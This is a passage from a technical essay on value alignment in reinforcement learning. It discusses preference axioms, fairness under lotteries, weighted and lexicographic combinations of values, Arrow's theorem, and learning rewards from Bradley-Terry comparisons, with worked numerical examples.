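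Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that discount factors above 1 can be rational as long as the distant future eventually counts for less. The argument uses seven axioms, the first four of which are a version of the standard ones. The fifth requires an agent to be indifferent between policies that produce identical behaviour. The sixth requires the agent's ranking of future plans to stay the same after it takes the next action. The seventh requires the effect of future steps on utility to shrink to zero as they become more distant.

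One of Pitis's examples has a walker who moves forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The walker can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. The utilities are:

| Behaviour | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 100 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 |
| Stay on the high path | 50 |
| Start on the middle path and jump down at once | 80 |
| Start on the middle path and jump down one step later | 70 |
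| Start on the high path and jump down twice at once | 70 |
| Start on the high path and begin jumping one step later | 60 |

These utilities satisfy all seven axioms, but no reward with a fixed discount can reproduce them. Any reward that fits the low path and the four descents makes staying on the high path worth 10 less than staying on the middle path, although under these utilities it is worth 50 more.

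Pitis also proves that, for any fixed discount below 1, a suitable reward gives the optimal policy its correct value in every state. However, the same reward may rank suboptimal policies in the wrong order, so an agent that never finds the optimal policy could settle on the more harmful of two suboptimal ones.

Memorylessness is also a poor fit for equal workload in the one-state task problem, where the fairest second assignment depends on the first. As with additive rewards, recording the earlier assignment in the state solves the problem.

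### Optimal policies without a reward

An agent can have an optimal policy even if its preferences violate some of these axioms. However, *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) shows that a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries does not guarantee one. The paper counts a policy as optimal only if it is the best choice after every possible history, including at the start. In its counterexample, the best plan at the start avoids a certain action, but after one particular first step the ranking favours that action, so no policy is optimal throughout.

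Adding consistency, one direction of the independence axiom, prevents this. Consistency requires that if B is at least as good as A, then B mixed with any C is at least as good as A mixed with C in the same proportions. A deterministic optimal policy then always exists, even if no reward function represents the preferences.

An owner might compare policies by expected crashes first and use expected scrapes only to break ties. These preferences satisfy independence but violate continuity, because even a tiny extra chance of a crash outweighs any number of scrapes. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that preferences satisfying the other three standard axioms and memorylessness can be represented by a vector of rewards, compared one component at a time in order of priority. But if crash probabilities are estimates, two policies will rarely have exactly the same expected number of crashes,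 so scrapes will hardly ever affect the choice. A designer who wants scrapes to matter has to decide how small a difference in crash risk to ignore.

Limits on expected harm violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues point out. Suppose a robot must take the fastest route whose expected number of collisions is at most 0.5. A fast route with one certain collision is unacceptable, so a slow route with no collisions is better. But tossing a coin between the two routes gives an expected 0.5 collisions, which is within the limit, and is faster on average than the slow route, so the rule ranks the coin toss above the slow route. Independence would require the slow route to rank above the coin toss. Someone who intended the limit to rule out dangerous driving might object to this result.

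Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define values by ranking trajectories, without asking for preferences over lotteries, and then use reinforcement learning to find policies that maximise the expected sum of rewards. Maximising that expectation is reasonable and standard in most work on reinforcement learning, but it does not follow from the orders. Their definition of "safety" ranks trajectories by how safe they are, while the agent's attitude to the risk of an unsafe trajectory comes from the reward numbers. If people are to decide that attitude too, someone has to ask them about risks as well as completed trajectories.

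### Fair outcomes and fair chances

Suppose there is only one burdensome task, and it is equally fair whether A or B does it. Every alignment function then gives the two trajectories the same score, so every policy has the same expected score. Policy dominance also ties all policies, because both trajectories are on the same level. The order therefore cannot represent the view that tossing a coin is fairer than always choosing A.

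Preferences over lotteries that satisfy independence cannot rank a coin toss between A and B as fairer than always choosing A. Choosing B is as fair as choosing A, so replacing half of "always A" with B cannot make it fairer. The weaker consistency condition of Colaço Carr and colleagues guarantees a deterministic optimal policy, so it also rules out preferences under which only the coin toss is optimal.

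The economist Peter Diamond raised this problem in 1967 as an objection to John Harsanyi. In 1955, Harsanyi had proved that if individuals and society all satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Diamond considered a choice between giving a benefit to one person for certain and tossing a coin to decide which of two people gets it. If the two outcomes are equally good for society, independence implies that the coin toss is no better than the certain choice. Diamond thought it was better, because it gives the second person a fair chance. He accepted independence for an individual's preferences but rejected it for society's.

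Harsanyi replied that social choices should meet standards of rationality at least as strict as those for individual choices. Another reply is that a preference for tossing coins seems to undermine itself. Once the coin has selected A, giving the task to A is a certain outcome, so someone who prefers a toss to a certain outcome should want to toss again, and so on forever. In 1989, Mark Machina answered with the example of a mother who has one treat for two children. After the toss, she can refuse to toss again because the losing child has already had a fair chance. This answer seems right, but it requires her preferences to depend on past chances.

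The philosopher John Broome offered a way to keep independence. On his view, "A does the task" is an incomplete description of the outcome, because it omits whether a coin was tossed, which affects whether A and B were treated fairly. An MDP can record the toss as an action in the trajectory. An order can then rank "toss, then A" and "toss, then B" above choosing A or B directly, and a reward of 1 for tossing reproduces that order. The randomness must come from this recorded action, because if a policy randomises internally and selects A, the trajectory looks the same as if the policy always chose A.

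With Broome's approach, we could make almost any preferences consistent with the axioms by adding enough detail to the outcomes, so he allows only distinctions that could justify a preference. Whether somebody had a fair chance seems to be such a distinction, at least for a burden that people cannot share.

Pitis raises the same issue for trajectories in general, since it is unclear whether to judge them by what happened or by what could have happened. Pitis's axioms therefore apply to "prospects", each combining a starting state with a policy. The distinction matters more for fairness than for safety. Expected return already penalises a reckless policy, because some of its possible runs contain collisions, but it doesn't penalise a policy that always chooses A, because none of that policy's possible runs is less fair than the alternative.

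The remaining option is to give up independence and rank policies directly. One could compare the expected number of tasks for A and B, so that always choosing A has a gap of 1 and a fair coin toss has a gap of 0. But with two tasks, this measure also counts it as perfectly fair to make the loser of a single coin toss do both. Adding the expected gap between their final task counts corrects this:

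| Policy | Gap between expected task counts | Expected gap between final counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, always A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One task, coin toss | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two tasks, always A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two tasks, loser does both | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Two tasks, one each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With this measure, a coin toss is fairer than always choosing A, and dividing two tasks evenly is fairer than tossing a coin for both. The measure is not the expected value of any alignment function, because the first gap depends on the policy's whole distribution over trajectories. The designer must also decide how much a fair chance should count relative to a fair result, and the equal weights in the table are only one option.

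## Combining several values into one value system

A delivery robot whose designer cares about both safety and speed needs an overall ranking of runs as well as an order for each value, because the safer of two runs is often the slower one, and then the two orders disagree. In Definition 3.3 of their order-first paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call an agent's overall ranking of trajectories its value system. This is again a weak order over 𝒯, based on a grounding. Two agents can agree about which runs are safer and which are faster but still have different value systems because one cares more about speed.

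Definition 3.3 doesn't say how the overall ranking must relate to the grounding. Taken alone, it would allow a value system that ranks slow, dangerous runs above fast, safe ones. Definition 3.4 supplies the connection by assuming that a weighted sum of the alignment functions represents agent j's value system:

𝒜ⱼ(τ) = w₁𝒜₁(τ) + w₂𝒜₂(τ) + … + wₘ𝒜ₘ(τ)

The agent's value weights, w₁ to wₘ, each lie strictly between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Because all the weights are positive, a run that is better than another on one value and no worse on the rest always ranks higher. In the companion article, an agent can also be indifferent to a value, which corresponds to a weight of 0. Neither paper allows negative weights, so no agent can prefer a run because it is unsafe.

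### From a vector of rewards to a single reward

Suppose that the return of a Markov reward function gives each value's alignment score. Together these functions form the reward vector R(s, a) = (R₁(s, a), …, Rₘ(s, a)) of a multi-objective MDP. For two values and two steps, the agent's total is

w₁[R₁(s₀, a₀) + R₁(s₁, a₁)] + w₂[R₂(s₀, a₀) + R₂(s₁, a₁)]

We can group the same terms by step instead of by value:

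[w₁R₁(s₀, a₀) + w₂R₂(s₀, a₀)] + [w₁R₁(s₁, a₁) + w₂R₂(s₁, a₁)]

Each bracket depends on a single state-action pair, so the agent has its own Markov reward function, Rⱼ(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a). The same regrouping works for any number of values and steps. It also works for expected returns, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can look for the agent's best policy using Rⱼ as its only reward.

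### City centre or highway

In the companion article's example of choosing between the city centre and the highway, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider an agent for whom efficiency is twice as important as the other value, with weights of 2 and 1. Dividing both weights by 3 makes them add up to 1 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | 2 × efficiency + sustainability |
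|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The agent takes the highway, although the city route is faster, and so more efficient, and efficiency is the more important value. The highway scores 0.3 lower on efficiency but 0.8 higher on sustainability, so the agent prefers it as long as efficiency has less than about 2.67 times the weight of sustainability. The article's sentence about this choice mistakenly calls the highway the more efficient route, but its formula correctly ranks the city route higher on efficiency, at −1.8 against −2.1.

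Changing the highway's sustainability score from −1.2 to −1.9 leaves the order for each value the same, because the highway still uses less fuel than the city route. But the change lowers the highway's total to −6.1, so the agent takes the city route.

A change of units can have the same effect. If we multiply every sustainability score by c, the totals become −3.6 − 2c for the city and −4.2 − 1.2c for the highway, so the city route wins whenever c is below 0.75. For example, if the scores are in litres of fuel and we convert them to US gallons, c is about 0.26 and the totals are −4.13 and −4.52. The article warns that the result depends on the units. Calling one value "twice as important" as the other has no definite meaning unless we specify the amounts of time and fuel being compared.

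Changing the weights can undo a change of units, but usually not a rescaling that stretches some gaps between scores more than others. For example, three routes that score (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) on two values all tie under equal weights. If the middle route's second score rises to 1.9, each value still ranks the routes in the same order, but no weights make all three tie.

So weak orders alone do not determine trade-offs. Two people could give "efficiency" and "sustainability" the same meanings under the order-first definition, adopt the same weights, and still disagree about which route is better because they chose different alignment functions. The orders settle the comparison only if one trajectory is at least as good as the other on every value. Otherwise, we can make either trajectory win under any positive weights by choosing alignment functions that widen the gap on a value where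 it ranks higher. The order-first paper therefore needs its grounding function for more than convenience, because the function contains information that the grounding leaves out.

### When two grounding functions are interchangeable

The companion article has a condition that is strong enough. Its Definition 7 calls two grounding functions equivalent if every linear combination ranks all trajectories the same way under both. Proposition 2 then gives a simple case in which this holds. G and Ĝ are equivalent if, for every trajectory,

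G(τ) = b × Ĝ(τ) + K

where b is a single positive number and K is a list of constants, one for each value. The proof takes two steps. Adding K raises every trajectory's weighted total by the same amount, and multiplying by b stretches all differences between totals equally. Neither changes which of two totals is larger.

The constants can differ between values, but b must be the same for all of them. If we halve all the scores in the original route example, the totals are −2.8 for the city and −2.7 for the highway, so the highway still ranks higher. If we halve only the sustainability scores, the totals are −4.6 and −4.8, and the city ranks higher.

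The condition in Proposition 2 is sufficient but not necessary. If one route were better than the other on both values, any scores consistent with the two orders would rank the routes the same way. For these two routes, equivalence requires only that the differences in their sustainability and efficiency scores stay in the ratio 8 to 3.

A designer also has to be careful about where to add constants, because K applies to whole trajectories. Suppose the city route has ten road segments and the highway has five. Adding 0.1 to the efficiency reward for every segment raises the city route's efficiency by 1 but the highway's by only 0.5. With weights of 2 and 1, the totals become −3.6 for the city route and −4.4 for the highway, which reverses their ranking.

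Asking people about risks, as the expected-utility axioms require, would fix the relative sizes of the gaps within each value. But each value would still have its own unit, and so its own b. Someone has to compare the values, for instance by saying how much longer they would drive to save a litre of fuel. It seems better to treat the answer as part of that person's priorities than as part of what "efficiency" means.

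### Values as voters

Combining the orders of several values resembles combining the preferences of several voters. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule that uses only rankings can meet four modest conditions. With values in the place of voters and trajectories in the place of candidates, the conditions are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces an overall weak order whatever weak orders the values have.
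- Pareto: if every value ranks τ′ strictly above τ, so does the overall order.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall ranking of two trajectories depends only on how each value ranks those two. (This is a different condition from the independence axiom for lotteries.)
- Non-dictatorship: there is no value whose strict preferences the overall order always follows.

If there are at least two values and at least three trajectories, no rule satisfies all four conditions. Majority voting among three values can produce a cycle, so it violates the first.

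Scoring by rank violates the third. Suppose we score each route on each value by counting the routes that rank no higher, including itself, and keep the weights of 2 for efficiency and 1 for sustainability. Two back roads are also available, both slower than the city route and the highway and both using more fuel. The city route then scores 2 × 4 + 3 = 11 and the highway scores 2 × 3 + 4 = 10. Now suppose the back roads' fuel use falls to between that of the highway and the city route. The city route drops to 2 × 4 + 1 = 9 and the highway stays at 10, so the highway now wins, although neither of these two routes has changed and the back roads are still worse than the highway on both values.

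Arrow's theorem concerns rules that have to work for every possible profile, or set of rankings. One grounding is a single profile, so a designer who has one grounding can write down an overall order without contradiction. The theorem becomes relevant if the same rule has to serve many decision problems, or if people later revise what they mean by "fairness".

In 1976, Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, and separately Robert Parks, published versions of the theorem for a single profile. They assume neutrality, which means that if the values rank τ₁ against τ₂ exactly as they rank τ₃ against τ₄, the overall order must treat the two pairs alike. Given enough variety among the trajectories, this again makes one value a dictator. But neutrality is hard to accept for value systems. A highway that saves 0.8 units of fuel and one that saves 0.1 can rank the same way against the city route on every value,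 yet it is reasonable to take the first highway and not the second.

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen replied to Arrow that the impossibility comes from using too little information. Sen showed that it remains even when the gaps within each voter's scale are meaningful, unless the scales can also be compared with one another in some way. If the gaps can be compared across voters, the scales can be combined by a weighted sum. Social choice theorists call this condition unit comparability. It allows exactly the changes in Proposition 2, which can add a different constant to each scale but must multiply all the scales by the same factor b.

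Many economists have doubted that anyone can compare a gap on one person's scale with a gap on another's. The comparison seems easier between the values of a single agent. Someone who regularly chooses between routes that are faster and routes that use less fuel has at least a rough exchange rate between time and fuel, which others could ask about. I expect much less stable answers for a pair like safety and fairness, which people rarely trade off so explicitly.

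If the values' utilities can be put on comparable scales, Harsanyi's theorem gives a reason to add them up. If we treat values as the individuals and the value system as the society, the theorem's assumptions imply that the value system's utility is a weighted sum of the values' utilities. Anyone who rejects the weighted sum has to reject one of those assumptions, and Diamond's coin toss example is one reason to do so.

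### Strict priority

Another option is to rank the values themselves by importance and use each one only to break ties left by those above it. This needs no exchange rates and satisfies Arrow's first three conditions, but it makes the most important value a dictator. In the route example, an agent that puts efficiency first takes the city route however much fuel it burns.

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) uses strict priority to define which policies are ethical. In that paper, a "value system" is a set of values with an order of importance, so the term refers to a ranking of values, not of trajectories. One example has a single choice among four actions, labelled here P, Q, R and S. The third value is the most important, followed by the first and then the second.

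| Action | Rewards for the three values | Place under strict priority | Total with weights 10, 1 and 100 | Total with equal weights of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (4, 3, 8) | 1 | 843 | 15 |
| Q | (1, −2, 8) | 2 | 808 | 7 |
| R | (5, 3, 2) | 3 | 253 | 10 |
| S | (5, 4, −1) | 4 | −46 | 8 |

The weights 10, 1 and 100 reproduce the whole priority order, and so do the smaller weights 3, 1 and 4. Equal weights rank the best action correctly but wrongly put Q last.

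Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that every finite multi-objective MDP has positive weights of this kind, meaning that any policy optimal under the weights is also best under strict priority. With two values, the more important one needs a weight so large that no gain on the other can make up for a loss on it. For each policy that falls short on the more important value, we divide its gain on the other value by its loss on the more important one. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so these ratios have a maximum, and any weight above it is large enough. With more values, we first combine the less important ones into a single reward and then apply the same argument.

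The safety weight needed to make the safest policy optimal depends on the environment. A weight that is large enough on one street map may be too small on another, where a riskier shortcut saves more time. A designer who reuses the weights in a new environment therefore can't assume that the safest policy will still be optimal.

### Designing rewards for a car

The same paper turns the proof into a method for designing an environment in which a learning agent will end up with the ethical policy. It treats the agent's own goal as one more value, called achievement, which may never come first in the order of importance. The method has three steps:

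1. Compute the policies that are optimal for at least one set of positive weights. These form part of what is known as the convex hull.
2. Sort these policies by strict priority and take the best one.
3. Use a linear program to find weights under which this policy beats every other policy on the list by a small margin. The weight for achievement stays at 1.

In the example, a car drives to a destination in a small grid world. Safety means not running over pedestrians, and comfort means avoiding bumpy ground. Safety has the highest priority, followed by comfort and then achievement. The car gets a reward of 14 for arriving and −1 for each step before that. It also gets −10 on safety for each pedestrian it hits and −10 on comfort for each bump it drives over. Pedestrians move partly at random.

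Step 1 produces 14 policies. The ethical policy has expected returns of 6 for achievement, 0 for comfort and 0 for safety, while a policy chosen only for achievement has 10, −20 and −7.5. Driving ethically therefore lowers the car's achievement return by 4, the same as taking four extra steps. Step 3 produces weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, which give the ethical policy a total of 6 and the achievement-only policy about −9.1. An agent trained with ordinary Q-learning on this single weighted reward learned the ethical policy.

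Safety is the designer's first priority but has the smallest weight, and achievement is the last priority but has the largest, so the weights should not be read as degrees of importance. Their exact values also mean little. The linear program is meant to find the smallest suitable weights by minimising the ethical policy's weighted total. In this example, the policy scores 0 on comfort and safety, so the total is 6 whatever their weights are, and minimising it does not favour 0.55 over a larger number.

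The method becomes slow as the number of values grows. In synthetic grid worlds with one dimension per value and seven positions along each dimension, it took about 6 seconds for four values, 49 seconds for five, 12 minutes for six and 4.8 hours for seven. Step 1 takes almost all of this time. If people change their minds about the values' order of importance, only the two fast steps have to run again.

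The later journal version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), reports that the car's ethical behaviour differs with the order of the values. This is desirable, but it also means that the guarantee is only as good as the order of importance someone supplies.

### Options that no weights select

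Suppose three routes score (0, 10), (4, 4) and (10, 0) on speed and safety. Many people would choose the balanced route, but no linear weighting ranks it first. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10(1 − w), 4 and 10w. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme routes always has a total of at least 5. Strict priority doesn't rank the balanced route first either, since the top route is (10, 0) if speed has priority and (0, 10) if safety does.

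If only long-run averages mattered, an agent maximising expected returns would not need the balanced route, because tossing a coin between the extremes gives an expected score of 5 on each value, while the balanced route scores 4 on each. But with the coin toss, every trip would be either as slow or as dangerous as possible, so someone who wants each trip to be reasonably safe has good reason to refuse it.

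The difficulty also depends on the alignment functions. Replacing every score with its square root changes neither value's preference order, but the routes now score about (0, 3.2), (2, 2) and (3.2, 0). With equal weights, the balanced route wins by 2 to 1.6. The order-first definition therefore doesn't exclude the balanced route, since the designer can pick alignment functions that favour it. Requiring each alignment function to be a sum of Markov rewards usually removes this option, because the square root of a sum is generally not a sum of single-step rewards.

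Non-linear rules can select the balanced route from the original scores. For example, a rule can rank trajectories by their lowest score, which is 4 for the balanced route and 0 for the other two. But such rules create two new problems.

The lowest-score rule may need a different kind of comparability between values than linear weights do. Adding 5 to every safety score doesn't change the ranking of routes under linear weights. Under the lowest-score rule, the three routes now get 0, 4 and 5, so the route that originally scored 10 for speed and 0 for safety wins. The rule makes sense only if a 4 for speed and a 4 for safety represent comparable levels, an assumption most designers couldn't justify.

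Combining additive values with a non-linear rule can also produce a value system that is not additive. Suppose each task in the two-step task problem trains whoever does it, and the two values are A's training and B's training. Each value is additive, because a reward of 1 for every task the person does reproduces it. If the value system ranks behaviours by the lower of the two scores, AB and BA get 1 and AA and BB get 0. This is the equal-workload order, which no Markov reward can reproduce. The agent has to remember how much training each person has had, and in general it must keep a running total for every value.

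The result of a non-linear rule can depend on whether it is applied before or after averaging. For the coin toss between the extreme routes, the lowest expected score is 5, but the expected lowest score is 0. Linear weights always give the same result in either order. Applying the rule after averaging is appropriate for someone who cares about averages over many trips, and applying it before averaging is appropriate for someone who cares about each trip.

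Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that linear weights cannot express more complex preferences. They consider combining the values with a neural network, but note that this would make it hard for people to see how much each value counts. As a compromise, they suggest letting the weights depend on the context, so that a driver who usually favours efficiency switches to sustainability in densely populated areas. This still gives a single Markov reward as long as the state shows which context applies. But it goes beyond their own definition of a value system function, which depends only on the trajectory's total score on each value. Two drives that use the same amount of time and fuel could rank differently because one burned its fuel in the city centre.

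One can also avoid committing to a single reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) take this view in *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to Silver and colleagues, who had proposed reward maximisation as an explanation of intelligence. They argue that a single number per step cannot account for some aspects of intelligence and that, even where it suffices, it brings unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour. The balanced route illustrates part of their case, since fixing the weights discards relevant information that the vector contains.

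Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to organisations such as fire departments, whose protocols must respect several values. They consider the ideal way to combine the values hard to define, and assume only that a protocol that does better on the values is preferable. An algorithm then finds the Pareto-optimal protocols, those for which no alternative does better on one value without doing worse on another, and the organisation's decision-makers choose among them. For example, if three protocols score (5, 0), (7, 2) and (6, 3) on two values, only the first is excluded, because each of the others scores higher on both.

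If nothing is random, this shortlist depends only on the preference orders, because changing one value's scores without changing their order never changes which trajectories are Pareto-optimal. The shortlist would also include (4, 4), unless the agent may toss a coin to choose between the extremes. However, people have to make the final choice for each problem, and the list can be long when there are many values.

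### Values with different discounts

Regrouping several rewards by step to combine them into one assumes that all values have the same discount, or none. A designer might reasonably want to discount speed, because an early time saving is more useful than a late one, but not safety, because a late collision is just as bad as an early one.

Suppose speed has a discount factor of 0.5 per step, safety is not discounted, and both have equal weights. In two steps, a robot will reach a crossing where it can take a shortcut that gains 3 points of speed and loses 1 point of safety. At the start, the gain is worth 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, which is less than the loss of 1, so the robot plans to wait. If it reconsiders at the crossing and discounts from there, the gain is worth 3, so it abandons its plan and takes the shortcut, even though it has learned nothing new. This could not happen if both values had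 the same discount factor, because the gain and the loss would shrink by the same proportion.

To stick to the plan, the robot has to remember that speed now counts for only a quarter as much as it did at the start. The combined reward for the shortcut therefore depends on how long the robot has been running, as well as on the current state and action. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) derives the general result from axioms and proposes a rule that needs one extra parameter per objective. If the problem has a fixed start, adding a clock to the state is enough. A designer can avoid the clock by giving every value the same discount, but discounting safety may change which of two runs counts as safer.

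## Learning a grounding from comparisons of behaviour

In problems of realistic size, nobody can write out a value's preference order pair by pair, so a designer has to estimate it from a limited number of human judgements. One option is to learn from demonstrations of good behaviour. For example, the designer can take safe drives by an experienced driver and use inverse reinforcement learning to look for a reward function that makes those drives optimal.

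In the companion article, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a small example to show why demonstrations are not enough. The example has one state and three actions, a, b and c, and someone who acts on the value always chooses a. Any reward function that gives a the highest reward explains this behaviour. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for a, b and c fit, and so do rewards of 2, 0 and 1, which reverse the order of b and c. The demonstrations are consistent with three of the 13 possible weak orders, which allow ties, so the agent has no basis for choosing between b and c if a becomes unavailable.

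A demonstrator who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more than one who never does. If actions a, b and c have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the demonstrator chooses each with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, they choose a 67 per cent of the time, b 24 per cent and c 9 per cent. From these frequencies, an observer can tell that b is better than c, and by how much. This is a poor way to learn about safety, however, because the observer has to wait for an expert to make enough mistakes.

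### Training on comparisons

People can compare trajectories that no expert would ever produce, so comparisons can cover bad behaviour as well as good. To turn them into rewards, both 2026 papers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two trajectories with returns G(τ) and G(τ′), it defines

p(τ ≻ τ′) = exp G(τ) / (exp G(τ) + exp G(τ′))

p depends only on the difference between the returns. If they are equal, p is 0.5. If τ's return is higher by 1, p is 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, p is 0.95.

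Researchers usually read p as the probability that a person picks τ. The companion article instead treats the formula as a way of grading a comparison. Each entry in its data consists of two trajectories and a number y between 0 and 1, which is the value of the formula for their true alignment scores. A y near 1 means that τ is much more aligned with the value, and 0.5 means that the two are equally aligned. The learner has its own estimate of the reward function, which gives a prediction p for each pair. It adjusts the estimate to minimise the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the pairs:

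L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Take the collision problem, with true rewards of 0 for a clear step n and −1 for a collision c. The runs nn and nc have true scores of 0 and −1, so the correct grade is 0.731. If the learner starts with both rewards at 0, it predicts 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693. One step of gradient descent goes as follows:

1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the difference in returns is p − y = −0.231, so a larger difference would reduce the loss.
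2. The runs share one clear step, so the difference in returns is R(n) − R(c).
3. With a learning rate of 1, R(n) rises to 0.231 and R(c) falls to −0.231.
4. The difference is now 0.462, the prediction is 0.614 and the loss is 0.613.

Further steps bring the difference to 1. The prediction then equals the grade, and the loss reaches its minimum of 0.582. The learned rewards are 0.5 for n and −0.5 for c.

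The update rule printed in the article has the wrong sign. It would move R(n) to −0.231 and R(c) to 0.231, making collisions look safer. That rule could hardly have produced the reported results, so the mistake is probably only in the printed version.

### What graded comparisons determine

The learned rewards in this example differ from the true ones, but they give nn, nc and cc returns of 1, 0 and −1, each 1 higher than the true score. Proposition 1 in the companion article generalises this. If the learner's model can represent the true reward function, training reaches the minimum of the loss, and a chain of comparisons connects any two trajectories in the data, then the learned return of every trajectory in the data differs from its true score by the same constant.

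The proof starts from the minimum, where every prediction equals its grade. A grade y determines the difference between two scores, which is log(y/(1 − y)), so the learned and true differences are the same for every compared pair. Adding these differences along a chain of compared pairs extends the result to all the trajectories.

Without the chain, the constants can differ. If people compare drives only within the same city, a flexible model could add 10 to the safety of every drive in one city and still fit all the grades. The same problem arises with language models, where annotators usually compare answers to the same prompt. These comparisons determine the reward only up to an offset that can differ between prompts, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains.

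Proposition 1 gives the guarantee needed to combine values. If the designer trains a reward for each value in this way, each return is off by a constant but has the correct scale. This satisfies the condition in Proposition 2 for grounding function equivalence, with the common factor b equal to 1.

The result covers only trajectories in the data, which matters when lengths vary. If each step earns 0.5 without a collision and −0.5 with one, a ten-step run with one collision has a return of 4 and a two-step run with none has a return of 1, so the learner ranks the run with the collision as safer. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer travellers' preferences, likewise warns that adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled.

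Proposition 3 gives conditions under which the learned reward is correct everywhere. It assumes that the true and learned rewards are both linear in p known features of a state-action pair. Each of p + 1 trajectories is represented by a row containing its total for each feature, followed by a 1. If the matrix of these rows has rank p + 1, so that no row is a linear combination of the others, then exact grades for all pairs of these trajectories determine the reward function completely. Any remaining constant shift in the trajectories' total rewards would have to come from a change in the feature weights, and the rank condition rules out any change that adds the same non-zero amount to every total.

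In the collision problem, let the two features count clear steps and collisions. No number of two-step runs can satisfy the condition, because their counts always add up to 2. The runs n, nn and c satisfy it. A grade of 0.5 for n against nn means that a clear step is worth 0, and a grade of 0.731 for n against c then means that a collision is worth −1.

These results assume that somebody can supply exact grades, but few people could say whether one drive is safer than another to the degree 0.73 or 0.88. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking people to rate each trajectory on a scale from 1 to X and using the ratings in place of the true scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. This makes one rating point equal to one unit of alignment. If people rate safety from 1 to 5 and speed from 1 to 10, the full range of speed counts for more than twice as much as the full range of safety, only because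 of how the questionnaire was designed.

### What win, tie and loss labels leave open

Graded comparisons contain more information than a weak order. In the order-first paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask only for a win, a tie or a loss, recorded as 1, 0.5 or 0. This matches their definition of a value as a weak order, but they train on these labels with the same Bradley-Terry formula, which affects the scale of the rewards.

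Suppose nn is labelled safer than nc. The loss for this pair is 0.313 if nn's return is higher by 1, 0.007 if it is higher by 5, and 0.00005 if it is higher by 10. The loss never reaches a minimum, so if some reward function fits all the labels and there are no ties to limit it, longer training keeps increasing the size of the rewards, and something other than the labels must limit them. In the order-first paper's two test environments, the designers either used a network whose outputs lie between −1 and 1 or clipped rewards to between −100 and 100.

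The labels also don't determine the relative sizes of the gaps, so they can't be used to decide whether a robot should risk a crash to avoid an otherwise certain scrape.

Repeated labels can reveal how much better one behaviour is than another if people sometimes make mistakes. If 73 per cent of answers favour nn over nc, the difference under the Bradley-Terry model is 1. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what several kinds of data can determine, even with unlimited observations, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The table gives their main results for rewards that depend on the state and action, ignoring steps that can never occur.

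| What the learner observes | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A policy with exponential noise of a known amount | Potential shaping |
| Comparisons of complete trajectories with such noise | A constant added to all returns |
| Choices between lotteries over trajectories | That constant and the scale |
| Comparisons of complete trajectories without noise | At least that constant and the scale |

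Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. These additions largely cancel out along a trajectory, so they change when the agent receives reward but not which actions are best.

Noisy comparisons determine more than noiseless ones because the model assumes people make more mistakes when two returns are closer, so the error rate measures the gap between them. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the precise form of the noise and does not hold for many other kinds of noise.

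Weighing the learned values against each other also depends on knowing how noisy the judges are. Suppose two drives differ by the same true amount in speed and in safety. Judges pick the faster drive 73 per cent of the time when comparing speed, and the safer drive 95 per cent of the time when comparing safety, because collisions are easier to see than small time differences. The fitted model gives a gap of 1 for speed and 2.9 for safety, so with equal weights, safety would count nearly three times as much just because judges can see it more easily.

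The judges' attention can vary from pair to pair as well. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a judge's answer as a mixture of the difference in reward, scaled by attention, and a default, such as a habit of picking the longer option. If nothing restricts the defaults, any reward function can explain the observed answers. If there are no defaults but attention can vary freely, the answers still show which trajectory is better, because attention cannot be negative, but not by how much. Collecting more answers of the same kind does not resolve either ambiguity.

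For a single reward function, much of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that most data sources determine enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment. Noiseless comparisons are an exception, because they don't show how much better one outcome is than another, and this matters when outcomes depend on chance. An undetermined scale is also harmless for a single value, but not when the designer adds several values together.

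When a tie is labelled 0.5, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the two returns towards equality, even if the judge merely failed to notice a small difference, as Luce's semiorders allow. Davidson's 1970 extension of the model gives ties their own probability, which is highest when the returns are equal and falls gradually as they move apart. A few ties between close trajectories therefore do not force their returns to be equal.

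### Asking about each value separately

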